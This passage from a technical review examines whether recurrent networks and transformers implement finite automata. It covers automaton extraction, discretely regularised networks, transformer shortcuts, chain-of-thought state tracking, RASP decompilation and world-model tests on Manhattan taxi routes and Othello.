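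The problems are partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which an agent has to act without seeing the full situation. The table compares four policies by their value, which is an expected total reward or a probability of success, so higher is better in every row. Alergia is an algorithm that builds a tree of histories and merges branches with statistically similar behaviour. SAYNT is a solver that uses no neural network.

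| Problem | Original network | Gumbel controller, 3 states | Alergia controller | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 117,000 situations | −12.56 | −12.71 | −13.76 (11 states) | −16.12 |
| Evade, 314,000 situations | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 (4 states) | 0.58 |
| Drone, 520,000 situations | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 (5 states) | 0.40 |
| Rocks, 11,000 situations | −48.17 | −48.70 | −51.49 (6 states) | −36.91 |

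Training the original network took about 23 minutes on a laptop processor, and extracting a controller took another 2 to 8 minutes. A program can then compute the controller's value exactly, whereas the original network's value has to be estimated from simulations. The count of three states makes the result look a little better than it is, because the researchers set that limit beforehand and the controller also needs an entry for every observation in each state. The Evade problem has about 158,000 observations, so its controller needs about 474,000 entries.

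In a harder setting, where one policy had to handle thousands of variants of a problem, the original outperformed its controller, and the gap widened as the original improved. When Hudák and colleagues removed the discrete layer from the surrogate so that its memory was continuous, it matched the original. The gap therefore came from the limit of ten states, not from poor imitation.

### Networks that are automata by design

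*DeepDFA* and the Softmax network in Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), *Differentiable Exact Learning*, drop the ordinary recurrent network. Their hidden state is a list of probabilities, one per automaton state, and each input symbol updates the list by multiplying it by that symbol's matrix of transition probabilities. Because this update is linear, the network is exactly a probabilistic automaton even when it mixes states, which isn't true of Wang and Niepert's mixtures.

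DeepDFA makes the probabilities sharper by lowering a temperature from the start of training. On randomly generated languages with three symbols, the researchers compared it with L* extraction from an ordinary trained network, averaging the best five of ten runs:

| States in the target | DeepDFA: accuracy, states, seconds | L* extraction: accuracy, states, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100%, 10.6, 43 | 97.4%, 296, 208 |
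| 20 | 99.9%, 18.7, 55 | 69.5%, 390, 334 |
| 30 | 100%, 28.0, 866 | 61.7%, 373, 2,424 |

DeepDFA is clearly the better way to learn these languages. But the comparison doesn't show that L* described its networks badly, because accuracy is measured against the languages rather than the networks, and the networks may have learned the languages badly.

The researchers also write that there is no difference between the trained network and the automaton. That is true at a temperature of zero, but their training started at 1 and went no lower than about 0.82, since they multiplied the temperature by 0.999 after each pass through the data, for at most 200 passes. At around that temperature, they found that the network and the automaton had the same accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the two are identical.

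Papazov and colleagues give their networks an unlimited grid to read, write and move around on, so each network only has to act as the controller. They train each network on traces of an expert program. The traces show each symbol read, each symbol written and each move, but never the expert's internal state. In the most ambitious task, the expert is a 15-state interpreter that can run any Turing machine written on the grid.

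A Softmax network with 30 states and 12,720 parameters learned this from 150 traces of five programs run on inputs of at most five symbols. It was then correct on every test of those programs and five new ones with inputs of 500 symbols. The longest test took 15.3 million steps.

The network passed these tests before any forced sharpening. Afterwards, the researchers trained it for another 5,000 updates with a penalty on each list of probabilities:

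1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The penalty is 0.5 for two equal probabilities, about 0.02 for 0.99 and 0.01, and zero when one outcome is certain. They raised its weight from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, then kept only the most likely transition for each state and symbol, which gave a controller with 28 states after minimisation. For a second version, whose matrices could contain any numbers, they clustered the hidden states instead and got 44 states.

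Papazov and colleagues proved that both controllers run every binary Turing machine correctly on every non-empty input. So three different machines, with 15, 28 and 44 states, perform the same task. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees a unique minimal automaton only when the machines must agree on all possible strings. Here the controller's moves determine what it reads next, so many strings never occur, and the machines can differ on those.

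Ordinary recurrent networks and GRUs, trained on the same kind of traces with numbers of at most three digits, also added 5,000-digit binary numbers correctly, so discrete transitions weren't needed for the long-range success. The Softmax network was harder to train. Only two of its nine configurations passed every interpreter test, and on decimal arithmetic it couldn't fit even small training sets, because its probabilities became extreme too early and the gradients vanished.

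### Which network does the automaton explain?

A regulariser can make a summary true by changing the network it summarises. How much this matters depends on when the change happens.

If a network was regularised from the start, as with DOLCE, DeepDFA or added noise, the automaton explains that network, and there is no earlier one to misdescribe. The automaton is only indirect evidence about ordinary networks trained on the same task, though van Rossem and Saxe's experiment shows that states can merge without any regulariser. Training an ordinary network on the same task and comparing the two networks' hidden states, not just their minimal automata, would help to show whether the automaton explains both.

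Fine-tuning starts from an original network, and Koul and colleagues' scores before fine-tuning provide evidence about it. Inserting the bottlenecks is an intervention on that network because it replaces every hidden state with a version rebuilt from a discrete code while leaving the original weights unchanged. The policy still scored 20 out of 21 in Pong and 94 out of 100 in Boxing, so it needed little of the information that the codes leave out. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to 32. Fine-tuning raised it to 423 but changed the network, so the eight-state machine describes the fine-tuned policy, not the one that scored 773.

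A distilled surrogate shares only its behaviour on the recorded steps with the original. Hudák and colleagues gave their surrogate more and larger layers than the original, and randomly switched off parts of its recurrent layer in training, so that it would do as much as possible without memory. A three-state surrogate is therefore good evidence that three states are enough for the task, but weak evidence that the original uses only three memory states. Even if the two policies have similar values, they may choose different actions.

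Two kinds of evidence could show that an automaton also explains the original network. The first is agreement on unusual inputs. Papazov and colleagues ran nine training schedules for binary addition with their unrestricted version. All nine networks correctly added random 5,000-digit numbers, but only five also correctly added numbers made of one repeated digit. They also constructed a 14-state controller that matches the expert on every sum of numbers with up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. An automaton and a network could likewise agree on ordinary inputs but differ on others.

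The second test is agreement under intervention. If the automaton puts two histories in the same state, swapping the original network's hidden states between them should not change its later outputs. Koul and colleagues' insertion step comes closest to this test, but it checks the total score rather than each transition.

Papazov and colleagues take a third route and prove that their controllers match the networks under stated conditions. For the Softmax network, let ε be the most that the hidden state ever strays from a single certain state, ρ the largest rounding error in a score, and μ the smallest lead of the right action over its rivals. The network and the controller always act alike if

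μ > ε + 2ρ

The difficulty is that the bound ε has to hold for runs of any length. If each step moved 10⁻⁷ of the probability to wrong states and none of it returned, nearly four fifths would be in wrong states after 15.3 million steps. Longer sharpening makes the amount moved at each step far smaller, but the researchers still have to assume the bound and support it with experiments.

### Deploying the simpler model

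Defenders of regularisation can reply that nobody needs the original network if people use the regularised one, or the automaton itself, because the explanation then describes what is running. Kolen had already accepted that an engineer who has found the automaton may discard the network. The 2026 studies mostly do this. Ginn and colleagues want transducers that run with little computing power on devices such as phones, and Hudák and colleagues want controllers whose value a program can verify. These uses require accuracy in Zhou's sense, but not fidelity to the original network.

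The loss in performance varies widely. It was small for the three-state controllers above and zero in Pong, but it was 45 per cent of the score in Breakout and 21 per cent in Space Invaders.

Forcing discrete states can also make training harder. Koul and colleagues couldn't train a good discrete policy for Atari from scratch, and Hudák and colleagues found that discrete memory slowed learning because it interfered with exploration. Both therefore trained an ordinary network first, so they still needed an opaque network to produce the simple model.

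Replacing the original network also doesn't explain the decisions it has already made. If a bank replaces the recurrent network it uses to decide on loans with an automaton, it can give reasons to future applicants. To explain last year's refusals, it would still need evidence that the old network worked the same way as the automaton.

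## Whether transformers compute automata internally

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer has no hidden state to pass from one symbol to the next, and it has the same number of layers however long the input is. A transformer with 12 layers therefore can't process a string of 100 symbols by applying a transition function 100 times in a row. Even so, transformers trained to imitate automata often give the right outputs.

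### The same outputs by a shorter route

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) explains how a transformer can simulate an automaton by combining transitions instead of passing along a state. Each input symbol defines a function that sends every automaton state to its next state. The transformer can combine two neighbouring functions into one without first computing which state the automaton is in.

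For parity there are only two functions. A 0 keeps the state and a 1 flips it. Two flips make a keep, and a flip combined with a keep makes a flip. Here is the string 10110110:

| Stage | Functions |
|---|---|
| Single symbols | flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, flip, flip, keep |
| Round 1, pairs | flip, keep, flip, flip |
| Round 2, groups of four | flip, keep |
| Round 3, all eight | flip |

Applying the last flip to the start state "even" gives "odd", which is correct because the string has five ones. The automaton reaches the same answer through eight successive states: odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even, odd, odd. The tree needs three rounds and never computes the state after the third, fifth, sixth or seventh symbol.

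Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on a string of T symbols with a number of layers proportional to log T. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length. Their construction represents each stretch of the string as a function from starting state to ending state, stored as a table with one entry for each of the automaton's |Q| states. In each round, attention fetches the table from an earlier position, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each position separately) combines it with the local one. Each round doubles the length covered, so the whole string needs about log₂ T rounds, or 20 for a million symbols.

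Some automata need even fewer layers. One layer is enough for parity. If attention weights all positions equally, it gives the proportion of ones and hence their number, and the MLP can then determine whether that number is even. This method uses the running total described in section 1 as an alternative to the two-state automaton. A fixed number of layers is also enough for every automaton that decomposes into counters that wrap around and memory cells that later symbols can overwrite. The automaton for the swapping task in section 4 does not decompose this way, so the conjecture about circuits implies that the task has no fixed-depth solution.

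To test whether training finds such shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new strings. The transformers were trained on at most a million strings, far too few for memorisation to explain this accuracy. Automata with more complex transitions needed more layers, as the theory predicts. Training was unstable, though, and accuracy sometimes fell as it continued.

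If a transformer solves parity by counting, it should fail on counts that were rare in training. For example, only about one in a thousand random strings of 100 symbols has more than 65 ones. When Liu and colleagues changed the frequency of ones in the test strings, the transformer's accuracy fell, with errors at the unfamiliar counts, while an LSTM stayed perfect. A two-state automaton would not be expected to make these errors, so they are good indirect evidence of counting. The transformer's accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training.

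There is less direct evidence from inside the transformers. One automaton tracks a position that moves left and right along a row with a wall at each end. In a transformer trained on it, some attention heads picked out the most recent contact with a wall. Moves before that contact are irrelevant to the current position. This matches a two-layer shortcut that Liu and colleagues had derived, but they looked at only a few attention patterns and do not claim to have identified the algorithms in general.

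In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied language models trained to follow a series of rearrangements of a few objects. They found two mechanisms, neither of which carries a state from one symbol to the next. Some models combined the rearrangements in a tree, much as in the parity example. Others first computed whether the overall rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half the possible answers, and then used a tree to choose among the rest. Models that used only the tree tended to generalise better.

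### What extraction recovers

L* builds its table from a network's outputs, so it works on transformers too. But the counterexample search that Weiss and colleagues added to it uses recurrent hidden states, which transformers lack. *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) instead uses the final activation vector at each position, from which the network computes its output. Adriaensen and Maene extracted Moore machines, which are automata with an output attached to each state, from one-layer transformers trained on strings of 32 symbols.

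In the first experiment, the transformers were trained only on valid strings, to predict which symbols could come next. One language consisted of 01 repeated any number of times. Its minimal automaton has three states, including a rejecting state. The machine extracted from each of the three transformers had only two states, and an illegal symbol left its state unchanged. On random strings of about 100 symbols, the transformers matched this machine almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 1.000. They scored 0.045 against the intended automaton. The extracted machine was correct in having no rejecting state, because the transformers had never learned to reject strings after training only on valid ones.

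Extraction can mislead by returning the correct automaton for a language even though the transformer does not follow it beyond the training length. For parity, the method returned the correct two-state machine in two of three runs. The transformers agreed with this machine almost perfectly on strings of about ten symbols, but at 100 symbols the average score was 0.928, slightly below the 0.933 that a rule calling every next symbol valid would have scored. The same happened with languages defined by whether a string's length is a multiple of 2 or 3.

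Adriaensen and Maene also looked for the automaton's states inside transformers trained to name the current state after every symbol. Where a transformer generalised well, strings ending in the same state mostly produced final vectors pointing in the same direction. For the multiples of 2 and 3, this held only at lengths seen in training, and for parity it never held. These directions are weaker evidence of mechanism than they look, because the next operation turns the final vector into the name of a state, so any network that names states correctly must already separate them in that vector. Interventions could show how the network arrives at those directions, but Adriaensen and Maene left that work for the future.

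The attention patterns are more informative about how the transformers work. A transformer that had to detect whether a string contained any zero attended strongly to zeros, and one that had to remember the first symbol attended to the first position. Adriaensen and Maene suggest that one-layer transformers can learn an automaton when a few symbols determine its state. This reliance on a few symbols also explains errors on long strings. Changing one symbol among n changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, so the transformer fails to detect a single zero if enough ones follow it.

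Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, worked with BERT, a transformer that reads a complete string and gives one verdict. They trained a recurrent network to imitate BERT's verdicts and its final vector for each string, then ran L* on the imitation. The table gives percentages for a selection of their languages:

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Automaton's agreement with transformer |
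|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Binary numbers divisible by 2 or by 4 | 100 | 100 |
| Tomita 3 | 92 | 97 |
| Parentheses nested up to 4 deep | 96 | 95 |
| Parity | 50 | 99.6 |
| Tomita 5 | 53 | 76 |
| Tomita 6 | 50 | 76 |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 48 | 69 |
| Binary numbers divisible by 5 | 51 | 72 |

In all five languages that BERT failed to learn, no symbol merges any states, so later symbols never erase the effect of earlier ones. The same feature made Tomita 5 and 6 hard for regularised networks. For divisibility by 3, reading the binary digit b turns the remainder r into the remainder of 2r + b, and different remainders stay different. By contrast, divisibility by 2 depends only on the last digit, and divisibility by 4 only on the last two. This pattern fits Adriaensen and Maene's suggestion.

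The 99.6 per cent for parity is not a success, because a one-state automaton would match a transformer that gives nearly every string the same answer. Such a transformer would be right half the time, since half the test strings belonged to each class. The recurrent imitation agreed with the transformer on only 50 per cent of strings, so the automaton can't describe the network it came from well either.

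For some languages that BERT had trouble with, the automata had around 30 states, which Zhang, Wei and Sun interpret as a sign that BERT memorised patterns. That is plausible, but an automaton that disagrees with the transformer on a quarter or more of strings is poor evidence of memorisation. The method also can't show that BERT steps through states, because the step-by-step updates belong to the recurrent network, and Zhang, Wei and Sun describe them as a simulation.

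### Writing the state down

A transformer can get a true running state by writing it out. Suppose it has to track the arrangement of some objects and writes the current arrangement after each move. To produce the next arrangement, it needs only the one it has just written and the next move:

new written state = f(last written state, next input symbol)

This has the same form as an automaton's transition function. Each written token passes through all the layers again, so the number of sequential computations grows with the length of the input. Writing also removes small errors, because the model has to choose one token from a finite vocabulary. The centroids in a state-regularised network have a similar effect on the hidden state.

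*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied how trained transformers simulate automata when they write out their reasoning, which is called chain-of-thought. The tests used three groups of 60 elements each. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The hardest, A5, consists of the rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. The model read a sequence of elements, then wrote the combined result up to each element in turn. It learned all three groups, while transformers without written steps failed on longer sequences. It also made no errors on sequences that mixed kinds of elements, even when each training sequence had contained only one kind, so it had not just learned patterns in the input.

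To find the components responsible, they ran the model on one prompt while replacing a single component's activation with its value from another prompt. If this shifts the model's answer towards the other prompt's answer, the component matters. The most important were the first layer's MLP, at the position of the next input element, and the last layers' MLPs, at the position of the last written state. Some attention heads carried the input element to the position of the last written state. The MLPs then act roughly as a multiplication table with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries, of which 60 lead to each state.

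Most neurons in the final MLP responded mainly to combinations that lead to one particular state, although only 15.5 per cent did so without any errors. Zhang, Du and colleagues defined two measures over the sets of active neurons, N and N′, for a pair of prompts:

compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, if both prompts lead to the same state

distinction = 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, if they lead to different states

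If two prompts leading to the same state each activate 50 neurons and share 45, compression is 45/55, or 0.82. Compression and distinction both averaged close to 1 at every step. High distinction is unsurprising, because these neurons help choose the next token, which differs between prompts that lead to different states. High compression is more informative, because the model could have used separate neurons for each of the 60 routes to a state but mostly used the same ones.

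The most direct tests of whether the written state matters replaced true states with false ones. The model still predicted almost perfectly when Zhang, Du and colleagues corrupted earlier written states, but its accuracy fell to 1.7 per cent when they corrupted the latest one. A model that applies the right transition to a false state must get a wrong answer, because in a group the same element always takes different states to different states. But guessing among 60 states would also give 1.7 per cent. Counting how often the model wrote the correct successor of the false state would distinguish the two explanations.

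Training can weaken this dependence. After training on sequences with false states, the model was right 89.6 per cent of the time even when the latest state was false, apparently by recovering the true state from other activations. When the training examples left out some steps at random, a linear readout could find the next three states in the activations. The model seemed to have learned a small shortcut within a step-by-step procedure, combining two or three transitions in one pass.

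The procedure did not extend to much longer sequences. A model trained on up to 20 elements got 99 per cent of sequences entirely right at length 20, 53 per cent at 23 and none at 30, while an LSTM made no errors. The multiplication table is the same at every length, so the errors most likely come from the attention that has to find the next element. On parity and bracket tasks, Liu and colleagues combined written states with a bias in attention towards recent tokens, and their transformers made no errors on strings longer than those in training.

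### Loops that run through the text

Ordinary text can also work as a written state, even if nobody designed it to. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a one-layer language model. This auxiliary network rewrites the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text and raise the probability of certain next tokens.

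Features can therefore trigger one another through the tokens the model produces. In the simplest case, a single feature responds to base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and makes more base64 likely, which activates the feature again. Variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE involve two features, one active on capitalised words and the other on underscores, and each makes the tokens that activate the other more likely. Bricken and colleagues also describe a system of four features for HTML, the code behind web pages, and another for chat logs.

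Bricken and colleagues call these systems of features "finite state automata"-like. A probabilistic automaton is a closer comparison, because the model draws its next token at random. The features are linked through the text rather than through the model's layers. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model learned to predict real text, in which one kind of token tends to follow another, and never learned the features as a system.

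The evidence consists of examples. Bricken and colleagues show which tokens activate each feature and which tokens it promotes, but they don't measure how well their automaton diagrams predict generated text. The number of states also depends on the size of the autoencoder. The autoencoder with 512 features has a single base64 feature, while the one with 4,096 has three. The HTML diagram omits the more complicated state that follows a token such as "href". Kolen's complaint that the observer picks the number of states applies here.

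Neel Nanda partly replicated this work by training sparse autoencoders on a different one-layer model. He confirmed that many features are interpretable, but he studied individual features rather than loops. Adriaensen and Maene cite the loops as a reason to think that state machines matter for models of natural language, although their own experiments used small formal languages.

### Programs as a rival description

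Much current research on transformers looks for circuits, sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, liken these circuits to the automata that Giles, Omlin and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks in the 1990s. But unlike an automaton, which covers strings of any length, a circuit usually describes one type of prompt at one length. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, cover strings of any length by turning a transformer into a short program that doesn't use automaton states.

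RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One operation selects positions, another averages information over them, and a third applies a function at each position separately. Huang and colleagues first rewrite the transformer in a version of RASP. The rewriting is exact if a normalisation step in each layer can be replaced by a linear one, but the program can be very long. It has 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent symbol in a string. They then remove every part that has little effect on the output and replace learned functions with standard ones where they can. This reduces the four-layer transformer's program to three lines, and a one-layer transformer gives an equivalent program.

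The program for parentheses nested up to 4 deep is nearly as short. It computes the shares of the symbols so far that are opening parentheses, closing parentheses and the start-of-string marker. After `(()` the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼. The difference between the first two equals the share of the single start marker, so one parenthesis is open. The program allows another opening parenthesis if fewer than four are open, a closing one if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none is open.

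A higher depth limit adds states to the minimal automaton, but in the program only the number 4 would change. The program and the machine that Adriaensen and Maene extracted for 01 repeated also make different predictions on illegal strings. After `)(` the shares are equal, so the program would allow the string to end. The extracted machine ignores the illegal closing symbol and counts the opening one, so it would not allow such a string to end. These descriptions came from different transformers, so they don't contradict each other, but illegal strings are a simple way to tell counting from clipping.

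A program and an automaton are sometimes the same. In the language of strings with some a's, then some b's, c's, d's and e's, the last symbol alone determines what may follow. Huang and colleagues recovered a program for this language that uses no attention, only a table from each symbol to its permitted successors, which is the automaton's diagram. By contrast, their program for copying a string without repeated symbols finds the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. An automaton would need a different state for each string it might have to copy.

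They trained transformers on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. On 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks, some transformers generalised to the longer strings, and the method found short programs for them. It also worked for 9 of the 14 regular languages on which a transformer generalised. It failed on every task and language where no transformer generalised. A program counted as a success even if it disagreed with the transformer at one or more positions on up to 10 per cent of strings.

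Huang and colleagues remove components and check the effect on the output, which gives better evidence about mechanism than L* does. But the failures are hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues take them as a sign that the transformer has no short program, though a limitation of the method could produce the same result. For nesting depth 3, replacing the normalisation step failed, although it worked for depths 2, 4 and 12. Programs also aren't unique in the way a minimal automaton is. Huang and colleagues found two different programs for one copying task.

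### When the match goes beyond outputs

Mechanistic faithfulness, as defined in section 1, requires a map φ under which the network's updates correspond to the automaton's transitions. A transformer that answers in a single pass has no update from one symbol to the next, so the part of the requirement about updates does not apply. The automaton's state may be readable from the last layer, but its transitions describe only how the transformer's answers change as the string gets longer. An automaton extracted from such a transformer therefore matches only its behaviour, and only for the lengths and counts that the shortcut handles.

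An automaton matches a transformer's internal computation more closely when the last symbol alone determines the state, because the weights can then store the automaton's diagram as a table. The match is also closer when the transformer writes out its states, since it carries out one transition each time it writes a state. The automaton still doesn't describe the attention that finds the next input symbol, so it may miss the part of the transformer that fails on long inputs.

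None of these studies settles which description suits a large language model. Zhang, Du and colleagues used GPT-2-style models trained on group operations, and Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer model. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model reduces to a simple program, though parts of it might. A model that reasons in writing can be tested directly by changing a written state and checking whether the next one is the successor that the automaton predicts.

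## Testing whether a model's outputs fit a finite automaton

Most models don't write out their states, and researchers can often see only a model's outputs. If they know the right automaton in advance, as with a board game or a street map, they can compare the outputs with it. The most common check is next-token accuracy, which measures how often the model's top-ranked token after a legal sequence is a legal next step. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) shows that a model can score almost perfectly on this check while encoding nothing about the automaton's states.

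Their example is a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players drop disks into a grid with seven columns until the whole grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column has room, so the state is the number of disks in each column. Take a grid 1,000 rows high and a model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7. Each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of states with no full column is

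(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

Every move is legal in those states, so the model passes in more than 99 per cent of states without tracking any disks.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal history, it has recovered the automaton's whole language. But a model that is nearly perfect on next tokens can still be very different from the automaton.

### Where two states come apart

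Shrink the game to two columns and compare two positions. In position P, column 1 has room for two more disks and column 2 for one. In position Q, each column has room for one. Either column is a legal next move in both positions, so a next-token test can't tell them apart. Longer continuations can:

| Continuation | From P | From Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 12 or 21 | legal | legal |
| 11 | legal | illegal |
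| 121 | legal | illegal |
| 211 | legal | illegal |

The last three continuations make up the Myhill–Nerode boundary between P and Q, because each is legal from P but becomes illegal from Q only at its last move. The continuation 112 is not on the boundary, because its first two moves already separate the positions. Vafa and colleagues give an example from the seven-column game in which two boards have the same legal next moves and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of length 29 do not separate them.

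To test a model, they take one history that leads to P and another that leads to Q. They then work out the model's own boundary, which consists of the shortest continuations that it accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Write B for the true boundary and D for all continuations that are legal from P but not from Q. Write Bₘ and Dₘ for the model's versions of each. Then

recall = |B ∩ Dₘ| / |B|

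precision = |Bₘ ∩ D| / |Bₘ|

Recall is the share of true differences that also hold for the model, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Suppose a model's only mistake is to accept 121 from Q. Its boundary is then 11 and 211, so its recall is 2/3 and its precision is 1. If it also rejected every sequence from Q that starts with column 2, its boundary would become 11 and 2. The 2 is a false difference, so precision would drop to 1/2.

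The distinction test measures precision and recall on pairs of different states. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. The same continuations are valid after both, so any difference the model makes between them is an error, and precision is 1 if it makes none and 0 otherwise. The two tests need to be read together, because a model that always guesses uniformly treats all histories alike and so scores perfectly on compression, but has zero recall on the distinction test.

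Language models give almost every token some probability, so a researcher also has to decide what counts as accepting a continuation. Vafa and colleagues required each token to have a probability above 0.01. Because they could not check every continuation, they sampled 30 from the model after one history and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The model failed the test if it rejected any of the 30.

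### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Their main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination, a list of turns such as N or SW, and an end marker. The automaton's state is the current intersection paired with the destination, which makes about 21 million states.

They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, shortest routes after random delays had been added to the streets, and random walks. The probe in the table is a linear classifier trained to read the current intersection from the last layer's activations.

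| Training routes | Legal next token | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with delays | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models score very well on the two standard checks. The new tests distinguish between them, and even the random-walk model failed the compression test half the time. When Vafa and colleagues limited the continuations to one token, the same model scored 100 per cent on that test, so its errors appeared only in longer continuations.

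They then added detours. At each turn, with some fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn. The table shows the percentage of rides that still reached the destination legally:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

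In a harsher version, the detour was always the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of a detour, 34 per cent of the shortest-route model's rides failed. Its test routes averaged about 39 turns, so only about a third of rides would have included a detour, and apparently a single detour almost always made the ride fail.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a route made an illegal turn, the algorithm added a false street, choosing the one that made the largest number of later turns legal. The random-walk model's map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers.

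A transformer that had learned the correct map but made occasional errors might also produce routes that yield an inaccurate map. To test this, a second map was drawn from correct routes, some with a random turn changed so that the share of faulty routes matched the transformer's. This map was much closer to the real one.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast between two existing transformers trained on the board game Othello, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Compression precision was 0.00 for the championship model and 0.98 for the synthetic one, and distinction recall was 0.27 and 1.00. When each of the model's moves had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a random legal move, the championship model completed 5 per cent of games legally and the synthetic model 97 per cent. By these tests, a transformer trained on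 varied enough games can come very close to matching the automaton.

They also tested eight then-current language models on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. The models solved 77 to 100 per cent of the fully specified puzzles but often judged the same new statement differently after two equivalent sets of clues. GPT-4 solved every one of these puzzles but scored 0.21 on compression. Vafa and colleagues write that no model scored above 0.40, but their table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B).

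These scores are out of date, and they were hard to interpret even in 2024. A model failed if its two answers differed for any one of five statements. If it misjudged one statement in ten at random, each pair of answers would agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and all five pairs would agree only 37 per cent of the time.

Tests of newer models measure whether they can work out the final state, rather than whether their outputs fit a finite automaton. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, exact rules and a list of events, and asked for the whole final grid. GPT-5.6 Sol got 95 per cent of grids entirely right after one event and 13 per cent after 64. A 5 per cent risk of a lasting error at each event would have left about 4 per cent right after 64, so a model that knows the rules but sometimes misapplies them could produce this decline.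 In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, by contrast, open models such as Olmo 3 7B did well when programs assigned each variable only once but failed completely on swaps.

### What a failed test shows

A model that fails compression may not have the automaton at all. It may also have it and apply it unreliably, or the cut-off for accepting a token may be responsible. The cut-off certainly affects the score. These are the random-walk model's results in a smaller run with different cut-offs:

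| Cut-off | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that the model falls short at every cut-off, but at a cut-off of 0.0001 it falls short by much less than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests. The choice of cut-off hardly matters for the shortest-route model, because its distinction recall never exceeds 0.29.

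A cut-off also doesn't distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. A model trained only on championship games sees few terrible moves, so it can't learn which of the missing moves are illegal. Similarly, a model trained on shortest routes can't learn which missing turns are illegal and which just lead away from the destination. The detour test avoids this problem because it checks only the move the model picks. The championship and shortest-route models also failed this test, so the cut-off can't fully explain their failures.

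The compression test is also very strict. Thirty continuations of 70 turns each make 2,100 checks, so a model that gave inconsistent outputs at one turn in 3,000 would fail about half the time. A score near 0.5 could therefore come from a model that is right at nearly every turn.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a direction for each intersection in the random-walk model's activations. To test whether the model uses these directions, they edited its activations to move it from one intersection to another, where a different turn led to the goal. The model chose the right turn for the new intersection in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with 0 per cent without the edit and 8 per cent when they used the direction for a random intersection.

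They then examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after both histories. The errors arose later, in the continuations. With the histories unchanged, compression fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the furthest. A typical training route began only nine turns from its destination, so the model had rarely been far from its destination late in a route. When it was, its signal for the current intersection weakened, and signals for other intersections could override it.

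This weakens the argument from the corrupted map. Changing turns at random imitates isolated errors, but a model that has lost track of its location may keep making turns that are legal somewhere else. The map-drawing algorithm would then add a long false street to fit those turns.

Losing track of its location explains only some of the model's compression errors. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every turn, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1. Their defence also doesn't extend to the model trained on shortest routes, because they could reliably read only 12.7 per cent of intersections from its activations, compared with 99.6 per cent for the random-walk model. The 12.7 per cent figure depends on the method, since the original study's probe was right 91 per cent of the time on a model also trained on shortest routes.

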